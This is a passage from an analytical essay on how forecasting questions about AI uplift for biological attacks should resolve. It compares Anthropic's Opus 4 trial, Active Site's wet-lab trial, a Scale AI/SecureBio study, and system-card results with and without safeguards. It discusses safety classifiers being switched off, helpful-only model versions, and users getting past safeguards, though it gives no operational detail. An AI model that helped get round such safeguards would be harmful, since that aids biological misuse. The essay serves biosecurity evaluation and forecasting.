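| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

The difference for Opus 4 is much larger than anything RAND or OpenAI had found, although the groups were small. Every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but close enough that Anthropic would not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections and released the model with them as a precaution.

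The result for Sonnet 4 comes from an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The trial may therefore understate what Sonnet 4 could do without safeguards. The model age was zero for both products, so evidence about current models was available 39 days before the question closed.

### How the question should have resolved

N/A is hard to defend. Both the Opus 4 trial and RAND's study compared people with and without a model, had them plan a biological attack or the acquisition of a weapon, and had experts grade the results. Someone could object that the account of the Opus 4 trial is not a "report", since it takes up only about two pages of a long system card. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's, as having a similar research design. That post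 appeared after the deadline, though anyone could have made the comparison in May.

The case for YES is that people with Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as people without it. The question's title is about increased access, and an ordinary reader might well call this a large increase. The commenter had also suggested statistical significance as the threshold, and a difference of 38 points might have met it even with small groups.

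The author's definition of access favours NO. Access meant a plan that experts deemed workable, and Deloitte found critical failures in every plan. If nobody in either group had a workable plan, the model had not given anyone access. This is the better reading of the text, but it does not fit well with the NO criterion, which requires "little change" from the earlier conclusions. RAND had concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of 2023, but Anthropic now considered the danger serious enough for new protections.

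The author would probably have needed the two advisers, so a forecaster in April had to predict both the next trial and how three people would interpret its result.

The resolution also depended heavily on one company's release schedule. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven AI developers, listed only Anthropic as having run such a trial. The table omits OpenAI's 2024 study, but few other results were likely to appear in time. If Anthropic had released Opus 4 six weeks later, the best available evidence at the deadline would have been the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and resolving the question NO would have been easy.

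Another market, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, resolved without waiting for a study. It used Anthropic's definition of that safety level and resolved YES on 23 May, the day after Opus 4 came out, apparently because Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had done so because it could not rule out the capability, which is a lower bar than showing that the capability exists, so the YES is weaker evidence of uplift.

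### Evidence that came after the deadline

Active Site's wet-lab trial, the largest so far, had barely begun when the question closed. Its results could not have settled a question about theoretical plans anyway, since the participants did laboratory work. But a question about laboratory skills with the same deadline would have closed before the trial produced results, even though the models used in the trial were already available.

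The study by Scale AI and SecureBio also came too late. Any help its three named models gave novices existed before the deadline, but the study appeared seven months after it.

Negative results can also be published late. In the same September post, Anthropic describes a wet-lab pilot from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, and both groups did surprisingly well. If Anthropic first disclosed the pilot in that post, the publication lag was at least eight months. The pilot was weak evidence because it had only eight participants and the tasks were easy, but a forecaster in April 2025 would still have wanted to know about it.

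### How delay lowers the chance of YES

The effect of such delays can be calculated. Suppose a question resolves YES only if someone has published evidence of a capability by the deadline, and NO otherwise. There is no N/A option. Let:

- t be the time when the capability arrives, counted from the opening of the question
- f(t) be the probability density of arrival at that time, which here means the chance per month
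- L be the time from arrival to published evidence, including any wait for a trial to start
- D be the deadline

If the capability arrives at time t, researchers have D − t left. Their evidence is in time only if L is no longer than that, which has probability P(L ≤ D − t). Multiplying this by the chance of arrival at t, and adding up over all possible arrival times before the deadline, gives:

P(YES) = ∫ f(t) P(L ≤ D − t) dt, for t from 0 to D

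In an invented example, a question runs for 24 months. Forecasters agree that there is a 60% chance that the capability will arrive in that time and that every month is equally likely, so f(t) is 60%/24, or 2.5% per month. Evidence always takes 14 months. An arrival in month 8 leads to publication in month 22 and a YES. An arrival in month 12 leads to publication in month 26, which is too late. Only arrivals in the first 10 months count:

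P(YES) = 10 × 2.5% = 25%

The forecasters should therefore enter 25%, although they all think the capability is more likely than not to arrive. Even if they were certain it would arrive within the 24 months, their forecast could be at most 10/24, or about 42%.

The 14 months assume that a trial can begin whenever it is needed. Suppose instead that trials begin only once every six months, and that the capability is equally likely to arrive at any point between two starts. The wait for the next trial is then between zero and six months, with an average of three. This raises the average delay to 17 months and leaves an average of seven months of arrivals that count:

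P(YES) = 7 × 2.5% = 17.5%

This is an average over possible trial schedules. If a trial starts in month 10, it finishes on the deadline and the chance is still 25%. If the last trial that can finish in time starts just after month 4, the chance is only a little over 10%. The timing of a single trial can therefore change the correct forecast by up to 15 percentage points.

#### What a grace period changes

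With a grace period of G months, the capability must still arrive by D, but the evidence can appear as late as D + G:

P(YES) = ∫ f(t) P(L ≤ D + G − t) dt, for t from 0 to D

If G is 12 months, evidence can appear until month 36. With a fixed delay of 14 months, arrivals in the first 22 months count, which gives 22 × 2.5% = 55%. With trials every six months, the period in which arrivals count averages 19 months, which gives 47.5%. The forecast is then much closer to the 60% chance of the capability, but the answer takes longer to get.

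A grace period also makes a NO more informative. In the example, the question never resolves YES without the capability, so the chance that the capability has arrived despite a NO is:

P(arrived | NO) = (60% − P(YES)) / (100% − P(YES))

| Evidence | Grace period | P(YES) | Chance that the capability has arrived despite a NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial can start at any time | None | 25% | 47% |
| Trials start every six months | None | 17.5% | 52% |
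| Trial can start at any time | 12 months | 55% | 11% |
| Trials start every six months | 12 months | 47.5% | 24% |

Without a grace period, a NO should lower forecasters' estimate of the chance of arrival only from 60% to about 50%. Treating it as evidence that the models are harmless would be a serious mistake. With the grace period and no wait for a trial, a NO lowers the chance to 11%.

#### What the example assumes

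The example assumes that someone eventually tests every arrival and that the test always detects it. In practice, the Future of Life Institute's table suggests that most developers had published no trial, and RAND's sample was too small to detect a modest effect. If researchers tested only half of the arrivals, the 25% would fall to 12.5%. If their trials then detected only 80% of real effects, it would fall to 10%. False positives would raise the figure, because a lucky result in a small trial could produce a YES without any real capability.

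The result also depends on spreading the 60% evenly over 24 months. If it were spread over only the first year, the chance of YES with a 14-month delay would be 50%. If all of it fell in the second year, the chance would be zero, because no evidence could appear in time. Forecasters who expect rapid progress near the end of a question's period should therefore be especially careful with the deadline.

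A further assumption is that everyone agrees on what "arrival" means. A capability might appear first in an unreleased model, then in a version for vetted testers, and only later in a public product, so the arrival date depends on which of these counts. For evidence from outside researchers, the natural choice is the date when they can first use the model.

Unlike the example, the Manifold question would have resolved N/A instead of NO if no similar report had appeared, so forecasters would not have lost merely because of a publication delay. But a report about an older model could still have appeared on time, found little uplift and resolved the question NO while tests of a better model were still under way.

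The delay also depends on who runs the trial. For Opus 4, whose results came out on launch day, L was zero, counted from the public release. If companies published on launch day for half of the arrivals in the example, and the other half still took 14 months, the average delay would be seven months and the chance of YES would be 42.5%, while the capability forecast would still be 60%. To get from one number to the other, a forecaster would have to find out which groups had trials under way and when they planned to publish.

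## A laboratory trial whose models changed during the test

Active Site's wet-lab trial began four days before the Manifold question closed and ran for eight weeks. During those weeks OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, and the researchers added them to the models participants could use. The trial measured the effect of a changing group of models, so it is hard to match to a question about any one of them.

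### What the participants did

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet.

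Participants received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Nobody taught them laboratory methods, so they had to work out the rest themselves. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models before random assignment. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the control group.

There were five tasks:

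- Micropipetting: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers
- Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA
- Virus production: getting human cells to make a harmless virus
- RNA quantification: measuring how much RNA a sample contains

The main measure was whether a participant completed the "core sequence" of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which stands in for the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

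### What the researchers found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had decided in advance to test only for an advantage from AI, so the p-value of 0.759 is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI if the models had no effect. It is high because the AI group did slightly worse.

Active Site published the success rates for each task in a plain-language summary, and the p-values come from the full paper:

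| Task | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| Core sequence | 5% | 7% | 0.759 |

Cell culture came closest to the usual 0.05 significance threshold, and the AI group finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). A forecasting question about cell culture could therefore resolve either way, depending on whether it counted everyone who enrolled or only this subgroup.

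Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95% interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, but dividing the two observed success rates gives 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses data on the individual tasks, and the AI group did better on most of them. A forecasting question about whether the uplift ratio was above 1 would have to specify which figure counts.

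After the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which group, the researchers also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little DNA for the original target to be realistic. A forecasting question based on the original threshold would not have matched the published success rate.

The trial also had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters in a companion study had also expected a clear advantage for AI. The control group's actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

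### Which models the participants used

On 26 June, participants could choose from Google's Gemini 2.5 models; OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4 series; and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. All had their safety classifiers switched off. Participants could change models at any time or consult several at once. The researchers blocked models from other companies, such as xAI's Grok.

GPT-5 joined the list on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. There was one session per day, so the share of sessions in which each was available is easy to calculate:

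| Models | Available from | Sessions available | Share of 39 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 26 June | 39 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 12 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18 August | 5 | 13% |

The figures for the two models that arrived during the trial are maximums, because people in the morning session on the day a model arrived may not have had it yet. A chart caption in the paper dates GPT-5's arrival to week five, but OpenAI had not released it by then.

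The share varies by task. RNA quantification opened only in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions, or 71%. The models added during the trial mattered much less for cell culture, the task with the strongest sign of uplift. Half of the AI group had succeeded at it by about the 31st calendar day, at least a week before GPT-5 was added, and 69% had succeeded by the end. Most of the successes therefore came from people who had used only the starting models.

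It is harder to establish how much participants used each model. The researchers counted tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the total, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have no separate count, so GPT-5's share was at most 41.7% and Opus 4.1's at most 25.7%.

A rough estimate is possible with some assumptions. Suppose that people used AI equally in every session, that each company's share stayed constant, and that everyone switched to the newest model from each company as soon as it arrived. Then:

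GPT-5: 41.7% × 12/39 ≈ 13%

Claude Opus 4.1: 25.7% × 5/39 ≈ 3%

The starting models would account for the remaining 84%. GPT-5's share would be larger if it drew people away from Gemini and Claude, and smaller if many people stayed with o3. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of influence. Some participants used almost no tokens and one used 1.4 million, yet heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

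### Why the models' effects cannot be separated

The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to AI or not, but not to particular models. Anyone who used GPT-5 in August had chosen it after at least five weeks of practice and was still working on unfinished tasks. If the AI group did better in August than in July, the reason could be the new model or the practice.

Comparing the two groups during August would not isolate the effect of GPT-5 either. The control group had the same amount of practice, but by then more people in the AI group had finished cell culture and were free to move on to virus production, so the two groups were no longer doing the same mix of work.

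A large effect from one newcomer could also disappear in the average. Suppose that control participants were equally likely to succeed in any session, that the starting models had no effect, and that GPT-5 doubled everyone's chance of success in the 12 sessions when it was available. The uplift ratio for the whole trial would be:

(27 × 1 + 12 × 2) / 39 ≈ 1.31

That is below the pooled estimate of 1.42 and well inside its interval. For the figure to reach the top of the interval, 2.62, GPT-5 would have had to multiply the chance of success by about six. The trial's overall result is therefore compatible with a very wide range of effects for GPT-5. The example is simplified, since success late in the trial often depended on earlier work done with older models.

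Paskov and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this trial, use the term "intervention fidelity" for whether participants receive the treatment that the study's design specifies. They think changing models threaten it in a way that has little or no precedent in other kinds of trials. GPT-5's arrival was still consistent with this trial's design, because the researchers had defined the treatment as access to the frontier models of three companies.

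The researchers added new models during the trial, which kept the treatment current but made the result harder to attribute to a specific set of models. If they had kept the list fixed from 26 June, participants would have finished the trial with models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already superseded.

Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial and wrote METR's account of it, says that four frontier models launched while it ran but does not name them. The researchers list only two models added during the trial. The other new models may have come from companies whose models the trial excluded.

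Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, most of it fixed, and considers it straightforward to add another model once the participants are there. Adding one is straightforward if all participants share the same list of models, as they did here, but measuring each model separately would require a separate group for each. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%.

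An easier improvement would be to publish the chat record results separately for each model. The records could not replace random assignment, but they would show how often participants used GPT-5 and on which tasks.

### How old the models were at publication

The full paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. That happens to be the delay Gringras and Salahshoor assumed for papers that do not state a testing date. The age of the models depends on which one is counted:

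| Model | First release | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 330 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 308 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 272 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 197 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 195 days |

Iacono's method counts model age from the newest model in a study, which gives 195 days for this trial. But that model, GPT-5, was available for less than a third of the sessions. The age is 272 days if counted from Claude Opus 4, which participants could use throughout, and 330 days if counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A forecasting question that accepted only studies of models less than nine months old could include or exclude this trial, depending on how the resolver read the rule.

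The dates for Opus 4.1 also differ, since participants received it 13 days after its public release. The date of access in the trial would be wrong for a question about when people could first use a model.

### Which questions the trial could resolve

Three invented questions show how these dates affect resolution. The first is, "Will a study published by 28 February 2026 show that GPT-5 gives novices uplift on laboratory tasks?" The trial cannot settle this because it has no separate result for GPT-5. If no other study appeared, the question would resolve NO for lack of evidence. A hurried resolver might instead treat the trial as a negative finding about GPT-5, since the model is on the list and the main result was not significant. The question would still resolve NO, but forecasters would wrongly take the resolution as evidence against uplift from GPT-5.

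If the question is "Will a trial published by 28 February 2026 show that models released by June 2025 help novices complete the core sequence?", the trial supports a NO fairly well, even though participants also had two later models. The later models were probably at least as capable as the earlier ones, so adding them should have raised the AI group's success rate if it changed it at all. The AI group still did no better than the control group. This reasoning would fail if the later models had made people less successful, for example by disrupting habits that worked.

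A positive result would have been much harder to use, because the resolver would have had to decide how much of the effect to attribute to GPT-5. Cell culture is a partial exception, since most of the successes came before GPT-5 became available.

The NO means only that the trial did not demonstrate an increase, and with such low power it could easily have missed one. The trial also covers only three companies' models. If "models released by June 2025" includes Grok or any other model the researchers blocked, the trial provides no evidence about those models.

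The last question is, "Does frontier AI as of February 2026 give novices uplift on laboratory tasks?" The trial was published that month, but it can't be used to resolve this question. Its reference list includes documents on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which participants had used. A resolver who went by the publication date would judge February's models by the performance of models from the previous summer. "Mid-2025" in the paper's title should help prevent that mistake, though a news summary might leave it out.

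### What carries forward to later models

The control group's results do not depend on any AI model, so they remain useful after the tested models have been replaced. Righetti writes that specialists had disagreed strongly about what novices could do without AI. He expects the new baseline to make a future result, such as a gain of 15 percentage points, easier to interpret.

However, the baseline for the core sequence is imprecise. With five successes among 76 people, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 14%. A 15-point gain would multiply a 3% rate by six but only about double a 14% rate. The baseline is also specific to these tasks, this amount of time and internet use without AI, which is now less common. A later trial could use it to choose a sample size, but would still need its own control group.

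Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, and this difficulty may also persist with newer models. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading about it. People in the AI group also became less convinced between week 2 and week 8 that the models were helping them, even though GPT-5 became available during that time.

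Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that this obstacle combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They base these estimates on the experience of SecureBio's scientists rather than on an experiment. The estimate for manual techniques fits the cell-culture result, where more than half of the control group succeeded within eight weeks. If they are right, some of the difficulty in the trial came from its time limit, and people with more time would overcome that part whichever model they used.

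Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill had another cause. In the original analysis of molecular cloning, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 appeared to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and four more used the wrong method to join them. That left 29 people who could have succeeded:

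Success rate in the original analysis: 12/56 ≈ 21%

Success rate among those with the right pieces and method: 12/29 ≈ 41%

Part of the obstacle was that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written requests better. This part of the obstacle should therefore shrink as models improve, and a new trial could find more uplift.

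However, some of the people who chose the wrong DNA might have failed at the bench even with the right DNA. In the control group, 18% completed the task without AI, so a new model would have to improve on what people can already find online.

Of the trial's findings, the null result is the least likely to apply to later models and users. The researchers note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, and that novices will probably get better at using AI for help. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem.

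The researchers acknowledge other limits that affect the result even for the models of mid-2025. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the cloning, and tested separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real attacker would have to manage all of that alone, so the success rates in both groups may be too high. But participants had only a short lesson in using AI and no software built around the models, so a more skilled user might get more help. The researchers therefore warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

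The upper limit of 2.62 on the pooled estimate applies to the same period. A trial of newer models could find that people with AI succeeded at the same tasks four times as often as people without it, without contradicting this estimate.

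## The same model tested with and without its safeguards

Participants in Active Site's trial used models with their safety classifiers off. Eight days after Active Site published, Scale AI and SecureBio released a trial of several of the same models with their safeguards on. A question such as "Does Claude Opus 4 give novices uplift?" could refer to either version, or to the version available to the public on the day the question resolves.

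### Three readings of one question

"Does model X give uplift?" can be a question about:

- **The version without safeguards**, which matters if users get past the safeguards or thieves steal the model's weights
- **The public product on the testing date**
- **The public product on the resolution date**, after any changes the company has made

The hypothetical model Alder 1 shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that 20% of the control group complete a task, and 50% of people with the safeguards-off version do, so the uplift ratio is 2.5. The public version's safeguards stop a share s of users at a crucial step, and those users then do as well as the control group. The uplift ratio for the public version is:

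U(public) = 1 + (1 − s) × (U(safeguards off) − 1)

On the testing date, the safeguards stop half of the users. The company later improves its classifiers, and by the resolution date the safeguards stop 90%.

| Version of Alder 1 | Success rate | Uplift ratio | "At least 1.5 times?" | "At least 2 times?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 50% | 2.5 | YES | YES |
| Public product, testing date | 35% | 1.75 | YES | NO |
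| Public product, resolution date | 23% | 1.15 | NO | NO |

All three ratios are correct, and the resolution depends only on which version the question means. The public version could do worse than the formula implies, since some of RAND's teams lost time on a model that kept refusing. Safeguards could also weaken between the two dates if a company loosens a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests.

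Safeguards changed the answer in this way in Amazon's radiological trial, where only the version without the added safeguards gave material uplift.

The public product on the resolution date is the hardest version to test, because a company can change a filter much faster than researchers can run a trial. The product may also be unavailable on that date. According to Iacono, Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted until 1 July 2026, so a question about what the public could do with it on 30 June would have had no public product to refer to.

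### Two trials published eight days apart

In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and were done entirely on a computer ("in silico").

Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long task. The time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design task.

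People in the AI condition could switch between o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and some other models. They sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, when Anthropic released it, but only 11% of participants used it, so the study is poor evidence about Opus 4 in particular.

Zhang and colleagues don't say when they did their testing, but that release, on 22 May 2025, also helps to date it. If the two months of written tasks were the whole testing period, it ended in late June, about eight months before the paper came out on 26 February 2026.

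#### The size of the effect

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. These are some of the mean scores:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 77.8% | 16.7% | Not available |
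| Long virology design task | 53.4% | 58.2% | Not available |

The long virology task was the exception, perhaps because the researchers had given both groups the most important published paper on the method. The AI group therefore had less to gain from a model that could find and explain such papers. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so more skilled users might have got more help from the same models.

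Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as novices being 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. After statistical adjustment, accuracy without AI was about 5%, which gives odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, which the paper reports as "over 17%". The ratio of accuracies is therefore about 3.5. A forecasting question with a threshold of "four times as accurate" could resolve YES based on the paper's summary and NO based on the accuracy figures.

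#### What the safeguards did

Most participants with AI (89.6%) did not indicate that safeguards had made their work difficult. The researchers got this figure by having a language model read participants' written comments, so anyone who never mentioned safeguards counts as having had no difficulty. The same method detected refusals in the comments of 22.1% of participants in the internet-only condition, where nobody was supposed to be using a model, so it is at best a rough guide.

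Safeguards had a much clearer effect when the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, with no human participants. Two models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. The average score for AI alone therefore reflects the companies' policies as well as the models' knowledge of virology.

#### Why the two trials disagree

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
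|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 February 2026 | 26 February 2026 |
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Questions and coding, up to 13 hours per task |
| Models in both trials | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | The same four |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On |
| Main result | No significant difference | Odds ratio of 4.16 |

Safeguards cannot easily explain the difference, because uplift was smaller in the trial with fewer of them. The type of work is a more likely cause. A correct answer is enough to score on a benchmark, but Active Site's participants also had to carry out the procedure. The participants, the time available and the measure of success also differed, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the effect of the safeguards.

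"Without safeguards" is also imprecise. Switching off the classifiers, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, does not remove the refusals a company has trained into its model. A helpful-only version, with few or none of those refusals, could help more.

To measure the effect of safeguards, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use the internet alone, the public product, or a version of it without safeguards, and give everyone the same tasks. With groups of equal size, this would take 50% more people than a two-group trial.

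### Applying a result to another version

A resolver will often have a result for one version and a question about another. Removing a model's safeguards should not normally make it less helpful, so some results carry over:

- If people get uplift with the safeguards on, they should get at least as much with them off.
- If people get no uplift with the safeguards off, they should get none with them on.

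Both February results carry over in this way. The uplift that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks should also exist without safeguards. Active Site's null result should also apply to the public versions of the models it tested, although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect for either version.

A model that gives uplift with its safeguards off may not do so in the public product, because the safeguards may block it. If the public product gives no uplift, the underlying model may still be capable of it and only be refusing requests. Neither February result applies to a public product whose safeguards or underlying model have changed since the test.

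The score of a model tested without its safeguards is usually, but not always, an upper limit on what the public version can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites OpenAI's tests of o1, in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological evaluations than the version without. One possible reason is that the extra training used to make a model stop refusing also damages its other abilities.

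### Trials run by the developers

After the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic kept running uplift trials and publishing the results in its system cards. This keeps the publication lag short, but the participants have generally used a version of the model that the public never had.

#### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which experts with doctorate-level training wrote a protocol for reconstructing a hard-to-make virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the grading rubric, which lists 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol unworkable.

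| Model | Mean score | Mean critical failures | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 9.57 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 8.36 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 5.8 | 1.97 times |

Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the control group from its own trial.

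Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Anthropic explains that uplift trials take longer than automated tests. It considers the earlier snapshot equivalent to the released model because the two performed similarly on automated tests.

That is reasonable evidence that the snapshots were close, but a small difference could matter here. Anthropic had decided in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times would be an important signal. The control group's mean score must have been about 66.8/1.97, or 33.9%, so a score of 67.8% with Opus 4.5, one percentage point above the actual score, would have reached that threshold. Neither similar benchmark scores nor a trial with ten people in the AI group and eleven in the control group can establish that the released model would have stayed below it.

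Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic generally reports results for the released model, but for automated tests of biological risk it reports the highest score from any snapshot. A question that resolves on "Claude Opus 4.5's score in the system card" could therefore refer to the released model, the highest-scoring snapshot, or the earlier helpful-only version.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also ran uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and then for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes another trial of the virus protocol task. The trial produced 33 protocols, but only 28 came from people:

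- 6 people had only the internet.
- 10 people had Claude Opus 4.6.
- 12 people had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview.
- In 5 further runs, the helpful-only version worked by itself.

A question that required "at least 30 participants" would depend on whether the resolver noticed the difference.

People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. The five runs without people averaged 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic labels only the Mythos Preview groups "helpful-only". If the Opus 4.6 group used a version with safeguards, refusals could explain some of the gap between the two models.

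Comparisons with the earlier trial are also difficult. Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged fewer critical failures than those with the newer Opus 4.6, possibly because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. The average for Opus 4.5 is 5.8 in its own system card and 5.6 in the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also lowered its threshold. In November, an average below 4.5 critical failures would have been an important signal, but in April the average had to be below 1.8. The result of 4.3 meets the November threshold but not the April one, so a question about whether the next model would "reach Anthropic's threshold" could resolve either way.

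The participants again used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic believes was comparable to the released model in the capabilities that matter for risk. Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its employees on 24 February 2026. If the trial took place after that, the publication lag was no more than about two months.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, mainly for cyber defence, and kept classifiers on it that block dangerous biology requests. The trial's results can be used to answer a question about the model without safeguards. A question about "the public version of Claude Mythos Preview" should be annulled, because the model was never released to the public.

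### One product name, two models

Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model released as two products, like the later 5.1 pair. Fable 5, the public product, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That supports a YES if the question is read as covering models without safeguards, although it is a company's overall judgement and not a trial result. It does not show how much help a member of the public could get from Fable 5.

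Fable 5 is harder to test because it can pass blocked requests to a less capable model. Iacono identifies that model as Claude Opus 4.8, so a user who saw only the name "Fable 5" could receive answers from two models. The difference between them was large on cyber tasks at least, where Anthropic calls Opus 4.8 "much less capable than Mythos 5". When Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May, it had concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier.

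Suppose researchers run an uplift trial with Fable 5, and the product passes 10 of each participant's 200 requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answers 95% of the requests, but success may depend on the other 10. The researchers would need a record of which model answered each request, and a simple count would not show how much each model contributed.

Researchers use harmless tasks, which may rarely trigger the safeguards, so participants would get the full capability of Fable 5. An attacker who asked about a dangerous pathogen would be more likely to get Opus 4.8, so the trial would overstate the help available to the attacker. But if harmless biology also triggered the safeguards, the trial would mostly measure Opus 4.8 and could understate what the main model can do.

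The second model can also change. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that quotes Anthropic's documentation, the public version by September was Fable 5.1, and its blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes Opus 5 as comparable to Fable 5 on many practical tasks but weaker on cyber attacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Opus 5 is still substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in general, so a user whose request was blocked in September may have received a better answer than in June, even if the classifiers blocked the same requests.

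### Product names and dated snapshots

Iacono calls names such as ChatGPT or Copilot "floating product labels". A dated snapshot is more precise, but it fixes only part of what the user gets:

| What a study names | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | The brand | The model and everything around it |
| "Claude Fable 5" | The main model's generation | Classifiers, standing instructions, the model that answers blocked requests |
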